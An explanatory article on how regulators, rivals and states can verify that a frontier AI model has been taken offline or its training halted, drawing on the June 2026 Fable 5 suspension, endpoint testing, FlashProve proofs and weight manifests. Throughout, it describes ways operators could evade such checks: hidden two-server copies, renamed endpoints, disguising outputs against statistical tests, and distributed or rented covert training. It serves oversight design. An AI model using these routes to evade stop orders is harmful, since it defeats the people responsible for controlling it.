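# Verifying that a frontier AI model is offline or that its training has stopped

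## What an order to stop asks someone to prove

Verifying that a frontier AI model is offline, or that its training has stopped, means using evidence to establish that a developer has obeyed an order to stop. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and a small number of companies run them in large data centers. The order may come from a company's own management, a regulator or the other party to a treaty. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how a US export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from every customer. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its own training.

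When an operator is ordered to stop, a verifier has to find out whether it did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, usually by detecting violations. That confidence can be high for one part of an order and almost absent for another. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, says the check should not compromise the AI system's security or expose proprietary information. This makes the verifier's job harder, because the strongest evidence is often what an operator least wants to hand over.

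### What runs, and what happens when it stops

A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and a frontier model can have a trillion of them. They can sit in a file on a disk, where they do nothing until someone runs the model. Anyone with the file can do that if they have enough accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs, built for AI arithmetic. The operator copies the weights into the accelerators' memory and sends in a request, and the chips compute an answer from the request and the weights. Running a finished model this way is called serving, or inference, whether the requests come from paying customers or from the operator's own staff and software. Serving does not change the weights.

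Training changes a model's weights. The accelerators run the model on a batch of examples, score the output, calculate which way to move each weight to improve the score, pool those corrections across the cluster and then adjust the weights together. This adjustment, called the optimizer update, has physical effects that can be measured outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the electric current of GPUs under many workloads and found training particularly recognizable by its optimizer update.

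Training in this sense includes pre-training, the long first run on a large amount of data, and fine-tuning, a shorter run that adjusts an already trained model. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training software uses the scores to update the model's weights. Much of a reinforcement-learning run is therefore the same computation as serving, which makes the two hard to tell apart. During any long run, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state from which the run can resume.

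An operator can stop serving a model by closing the gateway, the software that receives requests. Customers then get an error message, but the model stays in accelerator memory and can answer requests as soon as the gateway reopens. The operator can go further by ending the processes that hold the model in memory. The memory empties and the power draw falls to its idle level, but the model file is still on disk and the operator can load it again.

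A training run stops when the scheduling software, which assigns work to the chips, ends the job across the cluster. Progress since the last checkpoint is lost, but the operator can load that checkpoint and resume the run from there. Neither taking a model offline nor stopping its training destroys the saved model, so an operator may be able to reverse either one before an inspector reaches the site. The chips are also free for other work. Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two countries, that a lab uses the same chips to serve customers, research stronger models and do safety research.

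### An invented site

Suppose an operator has one declared site, meaning a data center it has disclosed to the verifier. The site has 20,000 accelerators in 2,500 servers of eight. Each accelerator is rated at 700 W and has 80 GB of memory. The operator's model has one trillion parameters (weights) of one byte each, so it is a file of 1,000 GB, or one terabyte.

At their full rating, the accelerators draw 14 MW, not counting cooling, the network or the other parts of the servers. One copy of the model fills the memory of 12.5 accelerators. Each server holds eight, so a working copy needs two servers, or 0.08 percent of the site's servers. Their 16 accelerators have 1,280 GB of memory, which leaves 280 GB for handling requests. If the operator used every server, it could run 1,250 copies at once.

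### Four verifiers

The company's own management has the most direct access. It can read the scheduler's records, question the engineers and enter the building, and it mostly trusts the people who answer. But it relies on the same staff and records that a dissenting team would use to keep a run going. Management may also prefer a shallow stop, in which case others can place little trust in its assurance.

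A national regulator can use legal powers where a company's management relies on trust. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026, gives an example of such powers. It would require an operator that receives an emergency order to confirm that it has carried the order out. The Secretary of Homeland Security would then have to check compliance by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Telemetry means the readings that a chip or server reports about itself. The Secretary could also subpoena documents and testimony, and could fine an operator up to $20 million for each day it violates the emergency provisions. Even so, a regulator has to know what to ask for, and its powers abroad depend on the applicable law.

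A rival company has no such powers. It can buy access to the public service, and it may hear things from people who change jobs. To learn more, it needs a go-between that both companies accept. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, and Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Such an evaluator could tell a competitor that a training run had stopped without revealing anything else about the run.

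A state has the least access and trust when it is verifying a rival state. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Without the other state's consent, a state can study satellite and infrared images, energy use, customs records and financial transactions, and it can encourage insiders to report. Inspecting data centers, chip factories and developers requires consent. Tracking or reporting functions inside the chips require an agreement that covers the hardware.

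Scher and Thiergart assume that a state trying to subvert such checks has ample resources. This rules out much of the equipment that might satisfy a domestic regulator, because an intelligence service may tamper with a device that a company's engineers would leave alone. They also think that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, though this requires the other state to let inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a state refuses to cooperate, verifiers could presume a violation, following the practice in nuclear non-proliferation.

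### Why an operator might stop in appearance only

An operator that continues after its competitors stop gains an advantage over all of them. Baker and colleagues argue that competition pushes even well-meaning developers to give low priority to the risks they impose on others, and they cite reports that leading companies fell short of their own safety commitments.

Gan models the same temptation for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. If only the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this source shrinks as the gap closes. If both countries pause everything except safety research, neither loses ground and both face less danger, but each would still gain from advancing in secret.

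The temptation to cheat grows as a pause goes on. In the model, installed computing power doubles every six months even while both sides comply, so a secret run that begins later needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years in. With less warning time, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the pause is worth to the parties. This happens at month 18.9 in the central example. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. Gan presents the inputs as illustrative, with assumed national payoffs, so the dates deserve little weight. The general trend is more credible. If chips keep accumulating, a check that deters cheating in the first month of a pause may be too weak by the twentieth.

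Inside one country the motives are more ordinary. A withdrawn model earns nothing, the staff may depend on it for their daily work, and a halted run costs a developer its place in the next round of releases. Fines weigh against this only so far as someone is likely to detect the violation. The size of the operator matters too. A model that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year earns over $20 million a day, so for such a model the highest daily fine under the *AI Kill Switch Act* is smaller than the revenue from openly ignoring an order. (A hidden service could not bill the public, so the sum applies to defiance more than to deceit.)

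An operator can honestly report a stop that did not fully happen. Control over an autonomous system is divided among many parties when its tools and credentials are spread across several companies' infrastructure, and Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

### What "offline" can mean

The *AI Kill Switch Act* separates several actions that people conflate when they talk about taking a model offline. It would require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, terminate users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down, though it does not define that last action. It helps a verifier to make finer distinctions than the bill does and treat "offline" as five claims, any of which can be true while the next one is false.

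The weakest claim is that the model is closed to the public, meaning that the consumer app and the public programming interface no longer accept requests. Closing it to partners is a separate step, since large customers may reach the model under separate contracts and at separate network addresses. In June 2026, Perez explains, Anthropic offered one underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with extra safeguards, and to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers as Mythos 5. Closing only Fable 5 would have left Mythos 5 available.

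The model may also be closed to internal use, both by the operator's employees and by any automated systems that call it. This could be the most important claim when an order responds to a dangerous capability, because an internal copy can still write code, run experiments or carry out attacks.

A stronger, physical claim is that the weights are not loaded on any accelerator. If that is true of every accelerator everywhere, nobody is using the model, whatever its access settings. But an operator that passes the test at noon can load the weights again at one o'clock, so the verifier needs either continuous monitoring or a claim about the weight files themselves.

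The fifth claim is that the weights are sealed or destroyed. Sealed weights still exist, but the operator can't use them alone, for example because someone else holds the key to an encrypted file. Destruction means erasing every copy, so a verifier who accepts it has to believe that the list of copies was complete. Scher and Thiergart describe the same problem with monitoring inference, which requires someone to know about all the inference taking place. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data center and monitoring that data center closely.

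An order may also forbid destroying the model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* requires an operator to preserve the weights and telemetry once an emergency order arrives, which could help investigators find out what went wrong. The verifier then has to establish that a working model still exists and that nobody is running it.

### What "halted" can mean

For training, the narrowest claim is that a particular job has stopped. The scheduler no longer lists it, the chips that ran it have gone idle or moved to other work, and no new checkpoints appear. A wider claim is that nobody has resumed training from one of its checkpoints, under the old name or any other. The widest claim is that no equivalent run is going on elsewhere, whether at an undisclosed site, on rented chips or at an affiliate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions renting data-center capacity in other jurisdictions as a way around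 checks that depend on a chip's location or on shipment records.

Baker and colleagues divide verification in a similar way. A verifier has to check that an operator's declared uses are accurate, that they account for all activity at known data centers, and that no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips exist. The first check covers whether a declared job has stopped. The second would reveal a resumed checkpoint as unexplained activity if it ran at a known site. Both checks would miss an equivalent run at a hidden site.

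The word "equivalent" needs a definition before anyone can check compliance. An agreement might cap the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, as Wasil and colleagues suppose in their main example. Such a cap would still allow research and smaller runs, including fine-tuning that makes an existing model more capable. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a durable halt would have to address algorithms and data as well as computing power, because advances in one can cancel restrictions on another. He lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

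Legislation has differed on whether stopping a model includes stopping its training. None of the four stopping actions in the *AI Kill Switch Act* mentions training, and the allocation of computing power appears only among the graduated measures for the Secretary to consider. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which covered the training of a model as well as the model and its derivatives.

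| Claim | Evidence for it | Who can see that evidence | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed to the public | Requests fail from many accounts and places | Any customer, so all four verifiers | Partner and internal use |
| Closed to partners | Partners' own requests fail; contracts and traffic records agree | Partners, management, a regulator with subpoena power | Partners missing from the list; copies that partners host themselves |
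| Closed to internal use | Internal access records; interviews with staff | Management, a regulator, an embedded evaluator | Use under another model's name; copies outside the logged systems |
| Loaded on no accelerator | Contents of chip memory; lists of running processes; idle power | Management; inspectors with access to the machines | Accelerators outside the declared site; reloading after the check |
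| Weights sealed or destroyed | Inventory of copies; custody of keys; witnessed erasure | Management; inspectors who were present | Any copy missing from the inventory |
| This job stopped | Scheduler records; time of the last checkpoint; a fall in power | Management and a regulator; a rival state may notice the fall in power or heat | The same work under another job name |
| No checkpoint resumed | A continuous account of what each accelerator does | Management; a verifier with telemetry or its own sensors | Resumption on chips outside the account |
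| No equivalent run elsewhere | Chip sales and locations; power and heat at other sites; insiders; intelligence | States and regulators, each in part | Small, scattered or rented capacity |

### Serving and training compared

Public serving is about the easiest thing in the field to observe. A regulator or a rival state's embassy can send a request as a customer and see whether the model answers. Private serving is harder to detect. At the invented site, a private copy needs only two of the 2,500 servers, and their sixteen accelerators account for 11.2 kW of the 14 MW rated total. They could serve only a limited number of users, but that may be all the operator wants. They could also be somewhere else, in a room that nobody would take for a data center.

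With training, by contrast, outsiders notice nothing while a run goes on, because a half-trained model has no customers. They may learn of the run only when a new model appears, after the order has already failed. A large run is detectable because it needs so many chips. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25 operations to train. If each accelerator at the invented site sustains 400 trillion useful operations a second, the whole site does 8 × 10^18 operations a second and finishes such a run in about two weeks. The two servers that could hide a private copy of the model would need about 50 years.

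This is why so much work on verification starts from computing power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the reasons: large-scale computing is detectable and quantifiable, a few companies control most of it, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms lack these advantages because both are easy to copy. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their proposals to activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

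However, the argument from scale fits pre-training best. A fine-tuning run may need only a small fraction of the chips, and a run resumed from a checkpoint needs only the computation that remained. An operator can also spread a run over several places. Scher and Thiergart expect covert training under a ban to be spread out this way, and they conclude that verifiers may have to monitor fairly small data centers, since clusters of around 5,000 chips could combine their work. A model can also become more capable by computing for longer when it answers, with no change to its weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives this as one reason the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules.

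### Why "everything off" is easier to check

If a whole site is ordered to switch off, its accelerators should draw no power, and any that do violate the order, whatever they are computing. At the invented site, the two servers running a private copy are much easier to detect when every accelerator should read zero than when they are part of a 14 MW load. The verifier doesn't need access to code or a theory of what training looks like. A person who can count machines and read a meter can do much of the work, though someone still has to allow for the power used by any cooling, storage and lighting that stay on.

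An order to stop training but keep serving is harder to verify. The accelerators stay hot and busy, so the verifier has to establish what they are computing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) states that rules allowing inference but restricting training require someone to tell the two apart on monitored hardware. An operator that wants to cheat will try to hide the difference, so 59 of the 93 training workloads in the paper's data are disguised.

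One approach is to have the operator declare its work and then test the declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compares a GPU's electric current with the current expected from declared idling and inference. The method needs no examples of cheating, but incomplete or corrupt recordings of the declared work can undermine it. Metering the power of a building that is supposed to be shut down does not require these recordings.

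Another approach, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, is for a data center to keep a register of its chips' activities and try to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. They think this would be hard to show with most methods of classifying work. In the example, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours at the assumed speed, and the site has 480,000 chip-hours a day. If the verifier can explain 99 percent of them, the rest would be enough for a secret run of that size in about four years. If the verifier can explain only 95 percent, the run would take under ten months.

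An order that lets some training continue is probably even harder to verify. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) judges that a regime permitting training within agreed limits is arguably more demanding than one permitting only inference. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes in its AI 2040 plan to verify inference first and training afterwards. The difficulty supports a practical conclusion in *Recent work on AI workload verification* by David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise: if governments agreed on a training pause now, they would probably have to close the data centers and check the closure with inspectors and satellites, and the sites could reopen once better tools were ready.

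Few governments will want the easy version, a site with its power off, for long. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would have the Secretary weigh the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, and it mentions moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model, which needs running accelerators. Safety research needs them too, so a powered-off site can't contribute to it. In Gan's example, safety research that both countries verifiably match keeps the agreement supportable until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

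## Checking that a model is no longer served

If a site stays powered because other models are still running there, the verifier has to check whether one specific model is still being served. The easiest first check is to send it requests, since a model that serves the public has to answer them. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 is a real case to study, though Anthropic suspended more than the US government had asked it to.

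### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on June 12, it received a directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend all access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including foreign nationals on its own staff. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive. The article calls it the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

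CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general public shutdown. Under its terms, Americans could have kept using both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Cutting off everyone also made the suspension easier to check. An outsider can test whether a model answers anyone at all, but testing whether it answers only Americans would require accounts belonging to people of known nationality and a lot of trust in how the operator classified everyone else.

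The closure took a few hours to reach users. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, still had Fable 5 in Anthropic's app and coding tool at 9:01 pm. He ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute through the API, the interface that other software uses to reach it. The model replied to the 36th request, but the 37th, at 9:59 pm, returned a "not found" error and a suggestion to use Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. This was four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the directive.

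AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reported that Anthropic told developers that new sessions in the app would run on the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while existing Fable 5 sessions would end in an error. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through AWS, saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models "for all users in all regions". By 10:25 pm Eastern Time, the reseller APIYI (2026) had published the error that its customers were getting from AWS.

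Access came back in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26. On June 30, 18 days after the directive, the Commerce Department ended its licence requirement, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1 and was due to return to the cloud services later.

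Neither of Anthropic's posts mentions anyone outside the company checking that the suspension was complete. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the unnamed US official confirmed the directive and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the government had relaxed the controls. Neither confirmation shows that there was no forbidden access in between. Willison's log and the reseller's notice are better evidence on that point, but each covers only one way of accessing the model on the first evening.

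### Requests at every public address

A more systematic verifier would begin with a list of addresses where the model is served. For the later Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the paid app plans, the company's developer platform, online marketplaces, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Resellers add more, as do independent gateways that forward requests to whichever company runs the model. The verifier would send requests to every address from many accounts and places, record the exact response each time, and continue until the order ends. At Willison's pace of roughly one request a minute, a script could easily send the 26,000 or so requests needed per address over 18 days.

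Neither an answer nor an error proves whether the old model is running. An answer may come from a different model, because the app moved people to other models without their asking. An error may come from an intermediary. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* announced that the gateway had deactivated Fable 5 on both its Anthropic and its Amazon routes because of "a usage-policy matter with Anthropic". The gateway's own decision caused the error its customers got, so they would have got it even if Anthropic had been serving the model to everybody else.

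The chance of detection also depends on which accounts the verifier uses. Suppose the operator of the invented site secretly leaves the old model open to one percent of its accounts. A verifier with *n* accounts chosen at random has a 1 − 0.99^*n* chance of holding at least one of these, so 299 accounts give a 95 percent chance of detecting the model. If only two accounts in a million have access, the chance with 299 accounts falls to about 0.06 percent. In practice the odds are worse, because a verifier usually has to open new accounts and the operator can offer the model only to old ones. Public requests can establish that a mass service has closed, but they are very unlikely to detect a service for a few chosen customers.

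### Routing and gateway logs

Behind each public address, the operator's gateway has a routing table that matches model names with groups of servers. After a suspension, the old name should lead nowhere or to a permitted model. An inspector would look for any other name that still leads to the old servers. National Law Review suggested that companies using Anthropic's models review "model names, aliases, routing logic, fallback behavior" for anything still pointing to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A regulator with access to the operator's systems can make the same search there and use the routing table's history to see who changed which entry and when.

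A useful request log records the time of each request, the account, the model that the customer named, the model that answered and the server it ran on. A request that goes straight to a server leaves no entry at the gateway, so the verifier should compare the gateway's total with the servers' own counts. Suppose the invented site's gateway logs 40 million requests in a day, while the servers count 40.2 million. The extra 200,000 average 2.3 a second, which a single copy of the model on two servers might be able to handle. They could also be retries or automatic checks that a server is working. The verifier can ask about the gap, but it does not establish a violation.

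The operator writes both sets of records and could falsify both. Customers' own records are harder for it to alter, and a verifier can use them to check whether calls are missing from the operator's logs. But not every customer has such records. Amazon's Bedrock service leaves logging of model calls off by default, so a customer that never turned it on may have few records of its calls.

### Cloud partners

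When a cloud company manages the service, the developer may not have the relevant logs. Anthropic's list for Fable 5.2, for example, includes one version on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. If the cloud company manages the service, the verifier should ask that company directly when access ended, in which regions and for which customers, whether anyone kept an exemption, and whether it can produce records of failed requests from after the cutoff.

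Amazon's notice in June covered all users and all regions, but it did not give the time the revocation took effect. The evidence for Google and Microsoft is indirect. On June 30 Anthropic promised to re-enable Fable 5 on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible, which implies that all three had cut off access to it. A regulator would want Google and Microsoft to confirm this themselves.

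A verifier needs to ask the partners about every name a model has. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, share an underlying model. By June 30, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 for the approved US organizations while Fable 5 was still closed. Someone who requested Fable 5 that day would have found it unavailable, even though its weights were running under the name Mythos 5. The government had allowed this use, but an operator could hide a forbidden one in the same way.

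### Use inside the company

The directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic wrote that it was removing access "for all users", but neither of its posts makes clear whether American staff could still run the models. During the suspension, the company trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and reported that in over 99 percent of cases the classifier stopped the bypass that had led to the directive. Some of this work may have involved running Fable 5, which the directive, as Anthropic described it, did not forbid American employees from doing. An order that banned all internal use of a model would forbid this, unless it made an exception for safety testing.

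To check internal use, a verifier needs a list of everyone and everything that can call the model, including service accounts (logins for software), because automated agents and test jobs may keep calling it after staff have stopped. An evaluator working inside the company can then repeat Willison's test from an employee's machine and interview people separately about which model they have used since the order. These checks cover only the systems the evaluator knows about. They would miss a private copy on two other servers, so finding it depends on accounting for copies of the weights.

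### Testing a renamed endpoint

An operator could also close the old endpoint, the address where users reach the model, and offer the same weights under a new name. A verifier can test each endpoint even if the operator refuses to show its routing table. Anera Labs notes that users can test whether an endpoint behaves consistently with a claimed model. Customers do this to check that the provider hasn't substituted a cheaper model, so they look for answers that differ from the claimed model's. A verifier enforcing an order to stop serving a model would instead treat answers that match that model's as the warning sign.

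The verifier needs reference answers from the old model, which outsiders must collect while the model is public. The directive arrived only three days after Fable 5's public release, so outsiders who had not saved its answers by then had missed their chance. If the operator has preserved the weights, a regulator could have the operator run the model briefly under supervision to produce a reference set. The verifier then sends the same questions to the suspicious endpoint, with the same settings where possible, and compares its answers with the reference set.

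The comparison has to be statistical because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose the verifier asks the model for the result of an imaginary coin toss. The old model answered "heads" 70 percent of the time, and the model that the operator claims to be running does so 50 percent of the time. The verifier asks 100 times and raises an alarm if 60 or more of the answers are "heads". The table gives the error rates for this case and some harder ones, calculated from the binomial distribution. The examples are invented, and they assume that each answer is independent of the others and that the operator does not try to disguise the old model.

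| "Heads" from the old model | "Heads" from the permitted model | Requests | Alarm at | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 100 | 60 | 99% | 3% |
| 70% | 50% | 200 | 121 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 50% | 400 | 220 | 98% | 3% |
| 52% | 50% | 10,000 | 5,100 | 98% | 2% |

The number of requests needed to tell two models apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between their outputs, so a difference one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many requests. This matters when the permitted model is closely related to the old one. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 3 percent, testing 40 endpoints that don't serve the old model would produce roughly one, so it makes sense to follow a first alarm with a larger sample.

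A real test would use many questions and add up the evidence. Each answer adds the logarithm of a ratio, its probability under the old model divided by its probability under the permitted one. In the 70 percent case, "heads" adds ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34, and "tails" subtracts 0.51. The total rises by an average of 0.08 per answer if the old model is responding and falls by 0.09 if the permitted one is. The verifier can add scores from different questions, so it doesn't need any single question that separates the models well.

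A verifier without reference answers for the permitted model can still compare the endpoint's new answers with the old model's stored ones. It measures the difference between the two sets, then pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups thousands of times, and measures the difference each time. If the real difference exceeds 99 percent of the random ones, the endpoint is probably behaving differently from the old model. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the sample may be too small. The verifier can calibrate the test by comparing the old model with other releases known to differ from it.

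A clear difference in answers does not rule out that the operator is still serving the model, either. The operator can change the model's pattern of answers with hidden instructions or different sampling settings, which take almost no resources, or with light fine-tuning, which takes a modest amount of computing. An operator that recognizes the test questions could also have a permitted model answer them. The rates in the table do not apply to any of these cases. To measure its detection rate against these disguises, a verifier would have to apply them to a known model and count how often the test still detects it.

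### Proving which model gave a reply

A cryptographic proof could replace some of this guesswork. A provider can already publish a hash of its weights, a short code computed from the file, but Anera Labs points out that this does not prove that the provider used those weights for a particular request. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype meant to provide that proof. Its Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a kind of short proof that anyone can check quickly without learning the secret data behind it, which here is the weights.

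The provider first makes and publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a mathematical fingerprint of them. Making the commitment took about 39 minutes for the test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. One commitment covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one. The client downloads the commitment as a 6.5 MB file.

The provider then generates a mathematical proof for each reply, showing that weights matching the fingerprint produce that reply when run on the prompt. A single H100 GPU generates proofs at about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. It can handle such a large model because it loads the weights in layer-sized pieces and uses only the roughly 17 billion parameters active for each token. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB.

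The client checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. This needs no GPU and takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor running 24 threads, or 21 seconds on one. The check fails if the reply did not come from the committed model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which describes Anthropic's technical report.

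These figures are Anthropic's own. Proving took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a common program for serving models, needed to process the same text. VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, while FlashProve would need about nine seconds. If the ratio held at the invented site, proving every reply from a service that occupies 200 accelerators would take another 14,000 to 19,000 accelerators, most of the 20,000 there. Proving one reply in a thousand would add only 7 to 9.5 percent to the service's GPU time. The client would have to choose which replies to check after receiving them, so that the operator couldn't behave well only for those.

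The prototype can't yet handle an ordinary chat service. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which activate part of the network for each token. Its proofs also cover a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token, whereas providers usually serve models with floating-point arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 conventionally generated replies matched the integer version's top choice at every position. An honest provider could therefore fail an exact check. A more tolerant scoring rule exists, but it gives a narrower assurance.

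The software also leaves some uncertainty. The developers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's security properties and to write a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier has agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof but has no formal guarantee. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. Someone would have to audit all three before a regulator relied on the result.

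### Why a valid proof leaves other copies unseen

ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could require a company to prove that it serves only approved models, without the regulator seeing its weights or hardware. The company would publish a commitment to each approved model's weights, and a reply from the old model under a new name would fail the check. A mature version could therefore be a good way to detect renamed endpoints. Someone would still have to establish which model each commitment belongs to, because every proof would be valid if the company committed to the old weights and called them the new model.

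Even with honest commitments, each proof covers only one prompt and one reply, while showing that a model is offline requires accounting for every computation on every accelerator for as long as the order lasts. At the invented site, 2,498 servers could be running an approved model and returning valid proofs with every reply, while the other two ran the forbidden model for the operator's staff. The staff would not ask for proofs, and the customers' proofs would stay the same. The forbidden copy could also be in another country. Collecting more proofs from customers would not help, because each one would describe another reply from the approved model. Proofs about training have the same limit, since a valid record of one run does not rule out a second run somewhere else.

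## Accounting for copies of the weights

To rule out a private copy on two servers, a verifier has to know how many copies of the weights exist and where each one is. The operator can list its copies and delete those it no longer needs, but it can't prove that the list is complete.

### Why nobody can prove a deletion

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so examining a model's weights cannot reveal whether someone copied them to a drive last month and took the drive home. Cryptographers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which one person sends another an encrypted message and later wants proof that the recipient has deleted it. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, point out that such a proof is impossible with ordinary digital information, because the recipient can copy the encrypted message first. *Composably secure device-independent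 encryption with certified deletion* (2020) notes that a certificate of deletion could show at most that the recipient had deleted one copy. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) makes the same point about a malicious server, which can always copy an encrypted file undetected.

All three papers avoid this problem by using quantum states, which in general can't be copied. The approach doesn't help with an existing model, because the operator already has the weights as ordinary bits and its accelerators need them in that form.

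Hashes can't show that every copy of the weights has been accounted for. If a file's hash matches the registered one, the verifier knows that this copy exists and is intact, but learns nothing about other copies. A hash that doesn't match is only weak evidence that the file isn't a copy, because changing one byte changes the hash completely. Searching the operator's disks for the registered hash will therefore find forgotten copies but miss any that someone has altered or encrypted.

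### What one hidden copy needs

The hypothetical operator's model is a 1 TB file, so it fits on a portable drive that can be stored without power. The file is 8 trillion bits, so sending it over a 10 Gbit/s link takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A 1 Gbit/s link would take a little over two hours.

The chips in the two servers that run the copy draw 11.2 kW, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. The servers' other components and the cooling need additional power, but a small server room could supply it. The operator could also round each weight from eight bits to four, which usually reduces quality somewhat. The file would shrink to 500 GB and fit in the 640 GB of accelerator memory in a single server, with chips rated at 5.6 kW. Finding a cluster this small outside the declared site is more a job for investigators and intelligence services than for auditors.

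### Drawing up the manifest

The verifier's main tool inside the company is a manifest, a list of every known copy of the weights. Each entry gives the copy's hash, format, location and creation date, the person responsible for it, the copy it came from and any key that encrypts it. Checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and compressed versions need their own entries.

Before anyone starts counting, the operator should suspend automatic copying and deletion and preserve its logs. It then submits its list, and the verifier searches the storage systems independently. Suppose the invented operator lists 62 copies and the verifier finds 65:

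| Location | Listed | Found | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disks in the serving clusters | 40 | 40 | Hashes match |
| Checkpoint storage | 12 | 14 | Two checkpoints left over from an interrupted run |
| Backups | 6 | 6 | Hashes match after a test restoration |
| Cloud partners | 3 | 3 | Each partner confirms separately |
| Outside evaluators | 1 | 1 | The evaluator confirms its copy |
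| Staff machines | 0 | 1 | A compressed copy that an engineer made for a test |

The verifier should compute the hashes itself or watch someone do it. Hashing a 1 TB copy at 1 GB per second takes about 17 minutes, so hashing 65 copies one after another takes about 18 hours.

The verifier next compares the manifest with the access logs. Suppose the finished model is the last file in checkpoint storage, and the storage log records 58 TB of reads from that file. Making the 51 copies outside checkpoint storage accounts for 51 TB, and two earlier integrity checks account for another 2 TB. The remaining 5 TB would be enough for five more copies. Someone may have restarted a few failed transfers, but then the network logs should contain matching errors. If nobody can explain the reads, the verifier should treat the manifest as incomplete.

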